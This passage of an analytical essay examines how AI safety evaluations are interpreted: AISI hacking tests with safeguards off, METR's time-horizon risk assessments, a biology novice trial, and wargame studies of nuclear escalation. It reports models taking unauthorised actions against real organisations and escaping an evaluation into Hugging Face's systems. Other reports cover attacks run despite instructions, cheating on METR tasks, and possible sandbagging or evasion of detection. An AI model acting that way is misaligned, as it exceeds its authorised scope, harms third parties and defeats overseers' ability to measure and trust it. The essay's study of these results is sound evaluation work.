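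Anthropic now argues at this level in its Risk Reports. The February report covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it did not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 edition, the blogger thezvi (2026) reports that that edition covers autonomy, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons. It estimates both the absolute risk and the risk that Anthropic adds, given what other companies are already doing. The second estimate also assumes that the other companies will carry on whatever Anthropic does. thezvi criticises Anthropic for leaving hacking out of the report's main threats and for conceding several objections without changing its conclusions, and notes that the trust with the power to commission an outside review had not done so.

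In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic also raised the concern that its staff, under time pressure, had used the model itself to repair the software that tested it and to analyse the results. It saw no significant risk in this case because it had found no sign that the model had dangerous aims. That judgement is reasonable, but it depends partly on tests from the same process.

### Novices in a laboratory

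Most biology tests measure how well the model answers questions, but the release decision depends on what a person could do with the answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2025 that measured this directly. In it, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five harmless tasks chosen to resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

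| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Anyone relying on benchmarks, on which the same generation of models outscored experts, would have expected a much larger effect. Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27 per cent with models and 12 per cent without. The trial therefore helps correct false alarm by showing that a model that answers virology questions better than a virologist does not necessarily turn a beginner into one. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

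The trial by Hong and colleagues is much weaker as proof that the models gave no help. Only nine people finished the core tasks, and two more successes in the group with models would have put that group ahead. The researchers calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

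In the trial, the models ran without their safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, so participants had more help available than the public did. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the products of mid-2025, because if unfiltered models made little difference to these novices, filtered ones would presumably have made no more.

A developer could not apply the result to a model released in 2026. Anthropic was already releasing Opus 4.6 when Hong and colleagues published in February of that year. The developer would have to assume that the newer model is no better at the things that held people back, such as choosing the right materials, where the older models often gave wrong answers. It would also have to assume that users are no better at asking for help. The participants had four hours of training, and 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded a picture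 for advice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

The trial also does not cover everything a real attacker would need. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. A novice outside the trial would find it harder. The trial could therefore overstate what beginners can achieve and understate how much a better model or a better-prepared user would add.

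### Tests with the safeguards off

The biology trial removed a safeguard and found little effect. AISI often removes safeguards as well, and its models have succeeded, which calls for a different reading:

| Safeguards during the test | If the model fails | If the model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Off | The public product would probably fail too, at that task and with that much effort | The model has the ability; the risk from the product depends on how well its safeguards work |
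| On | The model may lack the ability, or the safeguards may have stopped it | The product can do harm as sold |

A model's success on a danger test with its safeguards off does not show that the public product would also succeed, though several of AISI's results in 2026 could be read that way. That reading is the opposite mistake to a developer citing a failure as proof of safety.

In July AISI reported that every model it had tested on hacking tasks sometimes tried to cheat, which it defined as taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rates as 12.6 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. Later that month some agents went further. AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, an agent had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's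 Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Willison quotes AISI's technical report as finding that the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knew, harmed nobody.

AISI reported in September on a simulated test of GPT-6 Astra, before OpenAI released it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed an attack on targets outside the permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the classifiers that would normally block such activity.

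In December, GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a simulated company network much sooner than AISI had expected. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11 completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

### The developers' reply

TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI responded to the December result by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version had stricter safeguards against the riskier kinds of help with hacking. OpenAI had explained the July conditions in similar terms. AISI had turned on live internet access to better match a human attacker's situation, and turned off the classifiers to measure the model's underlying ability. It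 had also not told the agents exactly what they could use the internet for.

The reply is correct about the product. Suppose a customer's agent faced the situation AISI simulated in September and attempted the attack at the same rate, in 29.2 per cent of runs. If the safeguards stopped 99 attempts in 100, the attack would succeed in about 0.3 per cent of runs, and if they stopped nine in ten, in about 3 per cent. The 29.2 per cent figure does not show which is closer to the truth. Assessing the product requires a test of the safeguards, which AISI treats as a separate line of work.

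Other conditions made the tests easier than real life. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) says the December network had no security team to respond, no real users, and one important protection switched off. A fault in the set-up also let the models start from a better position than AISI had intended. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same advantage, in which case the comparison between the models is still valid, but the test doesn't show that Astra could have broken in from outside.

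AISI said the September test's main limitation was that the model might have noticed it was in a simulation. This could have made it more reckless, if it thought nothing was real, or more careful, if it suspected it was being watched. Astra also often asked for permission and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, when a human supervisor might have said no. It sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

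The July result matters even though test conditions differ from normal use. Scientific American makes clear that AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not escape, but they still reached real people. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Claude models also gained unauthorised access to three organisations during Anthropic's tests. None of these victims was dealing with the public product. A developer can therefore set such results aside more easily when deciding whether the product is safe to sell than when deciding whether the model is safe to test.

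AISI's stated mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of advanced AI, and it never offered its results as a verdict on products. It has said that the science is too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe. Measuring ability with the safeguards off suits its mission, because safeguards can fail and another developer may release a similar model without them. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports AISI's view that the models can do at least as much as the December figures show. The same article mentions the missing safeguards, then raises the question of whether AI attacks caused recent failures at government agencies, including one at Britain's benefits department. AISI's test could not show which model, if any, was involved there.

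Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations on defending their networks, used the December result more carefully. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the result "should not be read as proof" that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He still urged organisations to reassess their defences, take old systems offline and practise their response to an attack. He needed to assume only that some attacker might soon have a comparable model without effective safeguards. None of the measures was new, he said, and most would be worth taking against human attackers anyway.

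## A measure of AI progress used in a risk assessment

A danger test describes a model as it was when tested, but the developer keeps training new ones. A model able to automate AI research could also cause harm inside the company before its release, so a risk assessment has to cover models that do not exist yet. In November 2025, METR attempted such an assessment for OpenAI. It relied mainly on the time horizon, a measure it had introduced earlier that year to show how fast AI was improving.

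### How METR computes a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times its tasks by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do them as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

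The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer. In a note of March 2026, METR gives the formula, which can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β is how steeply success falls off. Turning the formula round gives the time horizon for any success rate p:

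$$\text{horizon}(p) = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (162 minutes) and an 80 per cent horizon of about 30 minutes. At 80 per cent success the odds of failure are 1/4, so 30 = 162 × (1/4)^(1/β), which makes β about 0.8. On this curve, the model would complete about 91 per cent of ten-minute tasks, 29 per cent of eight-hour tasks and 16 per cent of 20-hour tasks.

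These are averages over varied tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people roughly that long, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. How long a task takes a person is therefore a poor guide to whether the model can do it.

### A rate of improvement and a level of ability

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. It found that the horizons of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, published a note with METR in January 2026 about what people could and could not conclude from it. He wrote that the most important numbers were the slope of the long trend and the date at which it would reach a month of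 human work (2030), and that the exact horizon of any one model mattered less.

Large errors in METR's human times can leave the estimated slope almost unchanged. If the times were all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. Individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another. The main untested concern is that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could distort the slope as well.

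A risk assessment usually depends on a model's level of capability, because it has to establish that the model is less capable than a dangerous one would be. An error by a factor of 2.3 could change a time horizon of 13 hours to about 6 or 30 hours.

Kwa also corrected common misreadings. A two-hour horizon does not mean a model can work alone for two hours, since models usually finish tasks much faster than people. It also does not mean people can hand over all their two-hour tasks, because some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds more than 98 per cent of the time. The formula would put Codex-Max's 99 per cent horizon at about 36 seconds, but Kwa says nobody can estimate such horizons without about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths.

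The tasks mostly involved software and research. Horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen. Kwa also warned that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work people can automate. To estimate from a horizon how much a model speeds up research, someone would have to measure how long people spend prompting the model, waiting for it and checking its output.

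### The assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR considered two ways OpenAI's models might lead towards an AI takeover. The models might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or they might "replicate", which means getting and keeping the money and computers they need to run without human control. METR asked whether either could happen within six months. It excluded misuse by people and did not assess whether the models had harmful aims.

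METR first checked that Codex-Max was on trend. Its horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes was a little longer than GPT-5's and fell between the values predicted by doubling times of seven months and four months. The 95 per cent interval ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

METR then checked whether the true figure might be much higher. The model had cheated in 14 of 385 runs, for instance by exploiting a flaw in a task, and METR had counted these as failures. Counting them as successes raised the horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Leaving out seven faulty tasks as well raised it to 5 hours 15 minutes. METR also tried running the model with other tools, but these seemed to make it perform worse. It read 81 records of the model's reasoning and found no signs that the model was underperforming on purpose, but warned that such signs might be hard to find.

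Next METR projected the trend forward. It resampled its data many times, each time estimating the model's horizon and how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models were growing. It started the projections 60 days before the model's release, in case OpenAI was already using equally capable models internally. It then took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, a value that only one in forty exceeded. This gave a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

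METR's estimate was cautious. By a rough calculation, seven months of growth from 2 hours 42 minutes, including the 60 days, gives 5.4 hours if horizons double every seven months and about nine hours if they double every four. METR reached 13 hours because it allowed for a higher starting point and faster growth. It then rounded up, judging that most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours.

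METR argued that a model with a 20-hour horizon would still not be dangerous in either way. Such a model would fail at least half the time at tasks like rebuilding a video game by playing it, if the task took a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. METR expected the model's 80 per cent horizon to be about a quarter as long, or about five hours, so it would also fail more than one in five day-long tasks. Codex-Max had failed all ten attempts at two projects of over 20 hours. Those failures are good evidence about Codex-Max but weaker evidence about its successors.

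To speed up researchers tenfold, a model would have to do nearly all the engineering with little supervision. If people spent more than a tenth of their former working time checking its code, the speed-up would be less than tenfold even if the model wrote the code instantly. METR thought checking would take at least that long in some areas.

### From test tasks to real work

All this concerned performance on METR's tasks, but the dangers arise outside them. To apply it to those dangers, METR assumed that models are less capable in practice than they appear on the tasks. It had seen models solve hour-long programming problems but make disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. In its early 2025 trial with experienced programmers, AI tools brought little or no gain in productivity, even on short tasks.

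Columbia's engineers made a similar assumption when they trusted Crater to overestimate damage. But they applied it to a block of foam 400 times the size of any test piece, whereas METR applied it to the next six months of models, with horizons at most about seven times that of Codex-Max. METR also gave a reason to expect the same direction of error, since much real work, unlike its tasks, is neither clearly specified nor scorable by a program.

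The whole argument needs at least five linking assumptions:

| Step | Linking assumption | METR's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| On-trend check | The test brought out the model's full ability, and the model did not hide any | METR's own checks; statements from OpenAI |
| Projection | OpenAI's models keep improving at about their past rate, with no breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power | Several years of data; confidential information from OpenAI |
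| 20-hour bound | Either danger requires a model with a longer horizon than that | Judgement about what such tasks demand |
| Real-world ability | Models do no better in real work than on METR's tasks | Experience with earlier models; the trial with programmers |
| Takeover risk | A takeover is unlikely unless one of the two dangers comes first | Judgement, with sabotage inside AI companies as an acknowledged gap |

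METR stated all of these in its report, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can say which step is wrong. It also said it had been making such projections for only about eight months and could not rule out a break in the trend.

Several steps in the assessment relied on statements from OpenAI. OpenAI told METR that nobody had suppressed the model's abilities, that it had not directly trained the model to hide its reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's results. It also said that it had shared any methods known to improve performance drastically and that it did not rely on the model for critical safety work. It gave METR private information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour bound. METR wrote that it had not verified these statements and assumed they were true.

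OpenAI's lawyers could have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR said the lawyers' review had not changed any of its conclusions, but advised readers not to treat the assessment as robust oversight. Outsiders can still use the assessment, as long as they treat its finding of low risk as conditional on OpenAI having told METR the truth.

### How the projection turned out

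METR later published horizons for several models, all with a larger set of tasks than it had used for Codex-Max:

| Model | Developer | Month METR published its result | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | February 2026 | about 6 hours |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | about 6.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | April 2026 | 5.7 hours, or 13 if cheating counts as success |
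| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | June 2026 | 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours |

The figure for GPT-5.2 follows from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which reports that Opus 4.6's horizon was twice as long as GPT-5.2's. The figures for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 come from secondary reports by Aigazine and by Smith (*GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*), so they deserve less confidence than those on METR's own pages.

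On these figures, every OpenAI model that METR measured by April 2026 stayed below 13 hours 25 minutes, even when GPT-5.4's cheating is counted as success. Nothing in the public record contradicts the projection, but the record does not fully confirm it, because METR had no horizon for GPT-5.5 and the projection was also meant to cover models that OpenAI had not released.

METR's figure of 13 hours 25 minutes was a worst case, so a horizon of 5.7 hours does not show that progress fell short of its expectations. Within six months of the assessment, METR measured Anthropic's Mythos Preview above that worst case. This does not show that METR was wrong, because it had projected the growth of OpenAI's models, but a government that had relied on the assessment to plan for AI in general would have been unpleasantly surprised.

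People who forecast the whole field had more trouble. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below 15 hours. After Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

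It is hard to tell how much of that jump was real. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours, and Lee points out that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, but none of its roughly 230 tasks was longer than 30 hours. In March, METR found that Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes on the private tasks alone, instead of 11 hours 59 minutes.

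Another of METR's checks shows that the measure behaves strangely near the end of its range. METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve the model's results, yet its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve of success rate against task length, and a flatter curve falls to 50 per cent later. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

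### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June the measure stopped giving a usable answer for an OpenAI model. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon with three treatments of the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
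|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR usually gives a model no credit for a run in which it cheats, because the model has not shown that it can do the task. The model may still be able to do the task, though, so counting the run as a failure is misleading if the aim is to set an upper limit on ability. Leaving out these runs avoids counting them as either successes or failures, but for Sol it removed all the data on several of the long tasks that METR most needed.

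For Codex-Max, the choice between failure and success changed the horizon by a factor of about 1.4, and METR could reasonably say that it did not affect the conclusion. For Sol, the factor was more than 20. A 20-hour bound, like the one METR used in November, would have held under its standard rule but failed under the other two. METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement, and anyone who cites 11.3 hours alone as evidence that Sol was no better than Opus 4.6 leaves that out.

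METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

In November, METR had measured Codex-Max and found that it was on trend. It had no reliable measurement of Sol, so it instead used the trend as a reason to believe that the model was unexceptional. That is a fair starting assumption, since most models have been close to the trend, but relying on it would miss the rare model that is not. METR had said that a sudden jump in ability was the main thing that could undo its earlier assessment. Only the benchmark scores, which came from the developer, could have revealed such a jump.

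METR was also somewhat reassured that Sol had cheated openly and that OpenAI had noticed other incidents and told METR about them, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse ones. METR said it might become more worried if later models seemed to behave better, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It said the usual tests before release could not settle whether they had, and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

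### Evidence from later in 2026

On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

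A working week is about 40 hours, twice the 20-hour bound of November 2025. METR's old argument therefore cannot cover GPT-6 Astra, and it had already expired because it covered only the following six months. But passing 20 hours is not evidence that the model is dangerous, because METR had called 20 hours too little for either danger and never said how much would be enough.

The assumption about real work has held up better. In the same update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. So agents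 reached a 50 per cent success rate on OpenAI's work only for tasks that would take a person a few hours at most. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that the famous charts badly mislead people about what AI can do. He calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, but they come from a rule of thumb that converts scores on another index into time horizons, not from METR's measurements. METR also times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster.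 Naam's figures are strong evidence against treating a time horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to an agent, which Kwa had also warned against. They support METR's risk assessment, which assumed that real performance would be worse.

But part of METR's evidence for that assumption is now out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, says that newer models speed up programmers materially, unlike those in the early 2025 trial. METR could no longer measure the effect reliably because some programmers refused to take part or withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI.

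By November 2026 METR was also studying the speed of research directly, with access to Anthropic's internal information. Newsroom America reports that METR found the pace of AI progress at the company may have doubled. That is well short of the tenfold increase in METR's earlier threshold, although that threshold concerned the speed of researchers and not of progress as a whole. This evidence addresses the question much more directly than a time horizon does, but outsiders can check less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

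## Language models in simulated wars and decisions on military use

A time horizon measures how much work a model can do, but governments also need to know how a model would behave in an international crisis. Researchers cannot stage a real crisis to test this, so they have had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play wargames in place of people. Some writers cite the results as reasons to keep such models away from weapons, while those who argue for adopting them mostly cite other tests.

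### Two experiments from 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models acting for governments would make conflicts worse. In each game, one model ran eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing each country's actions from a list of 27 that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Each of the five models played ten games in a peaceful scenario, ten after an invasion and ten after a cyberattack.

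All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly later. Nuclear strikes were rare in most cases. They made up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions in the peaceful scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none in 30 games each. But they made up about 7 per cent of the actions of a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in safety and following instructions. The explanation it generated for one was "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues say that this version does not represent the models companies deploy.

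The finding of early escalation depends partly on the scoring. A peaceful action counted as -2 points and a show of force as +4, so a country that took equal numbers of each would seem to be escalating. Rivera and colleagues also report results on two other scales, and they call the study an "illustrative proof-of-concept" rather than a comprehensive evaluation of the risks.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a wargame. The 214 experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president during a fictional standoff with China near Taiwan. The researchers then told GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to simulate such teams, running 80 games for each set-up. The game was designed to study how a new AI-enabled weapon would affect a crisis, but it also suited the comparison because the models got the same briefing and options as the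 experts.

There were 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts in how often it chose 16 of them, GPT-4 ten and GPT-4o nine. The significant differences went in both directions. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the new weapon select targets. The simulated team members hardly ever disagreed, and describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices.

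Rivera and colleagues used their results to urge caution before anyone deploys models that make strategic military or diplomatic decisions on their own, and Lamparth and colleagues used theirs to discourage any real use of this kind. All the models they tested are now several generations old.

### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in 21 games totalling 329 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention, then chose an action that could differ from the announced intention. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In a blog post, *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) explained that he wanted to understand why the models made their decisions as well as what they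 decided.

The press mostly reported what the models decided. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* says that at least one side used them in 20 of the 21 games. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts the share of games at about 75 per cent. That figure may be a share of sides rather than games, since Payne's results for each model imply that 32 of the 42 sides, or 76 per cent, crossed his threshold for tactical nuclear use.

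That threshold also covers every move at or above a certain point on the ladder of options, including threats of a strategic strike. A side that made such a threat without firing anything would therefore count as having used tactical weapons.

The rules of the game also encouraged escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A player trying to win therefore had good reason to avoid the eight concessions, and no model ever chose one, which Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". He also concludes that the side more willing to escalate gains leverage, provided it keeps escalation under control. The rules partly guaranteed that result, so the games are weak evidence that it holds in real crises.

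The simulation represented accidents by sometimes raising a nuclear-level move by one to three steps. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* counts 46 such accidents, or about one move in 14, and objects that Payne's totals include them. His table shows GPT-5.2 reaching all-out nuclear war in 14 per cent of its games, but both cases were accidents, as Payne acknowledges. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war, which it did once.

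The simulation caused at least one accident in 86 per cent of games. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, misreported this figure as the share of simulations in which the models had gone beyond what was appropriate according to their own reasoning. The error gave readers a false reason for alarm, and they could have discovered it only by checking the rules.

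Payne's finding about deadlines is harder to explain by the rules, because the territory rule was the same with and without a deadline. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not be the whole cause. But a tester who had run only the games without a deadline would have reported that GPT-5.2 was restrained, and an official might have relied on that report in a crisis with an ultimatum.

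### The same models as advisers

As Payne notes, nobody proposes that language models should make nuclear decisions. Models are more likely to advise the people who make those decisions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that role in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about crises, and asked eight models to recommend a response from a fixed set. They varied the country being advised and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt to every model five times.

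The models rarely recommended using nuclear weapons:

| Model family | Playing a leader: share of sides that crossed Payne's tactical threshold | Giving advice: share of crisis answers that recommended nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 86% (Sonnet 4) | 0% (Sonnet 4.5) |
| Gemini | 79% (3 Flash) | 1.9% (3.1 Pro Preview) |
| GPT | 64% (GPT-5.2) | below 1.9% (GPT-5.2) |

The columns are not directly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a game and only one in a question. This difference explains only part of the gap. A model that chose nuclear use 2 per cent of the time, independently on each turn, would choose it at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged roughly 16 turns. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the broader threshold, the accidents, the reward for escalating, the pressure of an opponent's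 moves and, for Claude and Gemini, the change of version.

Playing a character may also have affected the models' choices. Payne's briefing described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and one scenario told the rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Claude cited that instruction when explaining why it had to press its advantage. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently with identical briefings, and that each kept its style whichever leader it played. The briefing was therefore not the only cause, but these results do not show how a model would behave as an adviser without such a briefing.

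Jensen and colleagues were more concerned that the models recommended threats and gave inconsistent answers. Depending on the model, between 8 and 22 per cent of crisis answers recommended a nuclear threat. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked a model once could not know whether it would answer differently if asked again.

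Part of this inconsistency comes from a setting that adds randomness to answers, and a military system could reduce that randomness. This would make the advice more predictable without making it better. Gemini was the most consistent model in crises, and it recommended nuclear use more often than any other model. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, so it is unknown whether a group of experts would have agreed more often.

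### From a game to a rule

An official who bases a rule about military AI on any of these studies has to assume that the options offered to the models resemble the real ones. Jensen and colleagues tested this assumption by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions. Models chose it in 19 per cent of answers about crises and in 14 of 24 about arms control. In all 14, they proposed cooperating under certain conditions, which the original options did not allow. Forcing a choice had therefore made some models look less cooperative on arms control than they were.

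The official must also assume that the tested model behaves like the one a military would field. Rivera and colleagues say that other prompts or further training could have made their agents more or less escalatory. Jensen and colleagues say that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the models they tested and needs its own evaluation. They also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. The title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests that being tested may also change how models behave.

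How much these doubts matter depends on the decision. Keeping language models out of nuclear command needs little support from the games, because barring a safe model would lose a government some speed or convenience, while trusting an unsafe one could lead to the destruction of a city. The policy also predates the studies. Members of Congress introduced a bill to require human control of nuclear launches in 2023, before Rivera and colleagues published. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control.

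*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses the results of Rivera and colleagues to argue for international limits on military AI. Its best argument is that nobody can yet verify that a model will avoid catastrophic escalation, and a few sudden escalations in a laboratory are enough to show that the danger needs checking. It also suggests that models might escalate in similar ways with biological or chemical weapons, which is plausible, though a game about nuclear weapons is weak evidence for it.

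Deciding whether to restrict models in planning staffs is harder, because the staffs might benefit from them. Rivera and colleagues list the usual arguments for military use, that models handle more information, work faster and may be less emotional. They also warn that officers may come to carry out a model's proposals with little thought. None of these four studies measured whether this happens, because none had officials make decisions with a model's help. The medical trial of chatbots showed how much results can change when a person has to act on the model's answer, as officers would in military planning.

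Planners still have good reason to be cautious. The results show that they cannot assume a commercial model is restrained or consistent, so they have reason to test their own system before relying on it. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue separately that AI could speed up a crisis and overwhelm leaders with information. Even a model that did well in every game could cause this, because the danger does not depend on the model favouring escalation.

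### Evidence offered for adoption

People who want militaries to adopt language models also rely on tests designed for other purposes. In 2023 the US Department of Defense tested five models on military planning in a simulated conflict. A colonel on the team, Matthew Strohmeyer, said that such a model "could be deployed by the military in the very near term", according to a Bloomberg report that Rivera and colleagues quote. An exercise like this can show that staff officers can use a model and that it produces plans quickly. Justifying deployment would also require evidence that the plans are good and that officers notice bad ones.

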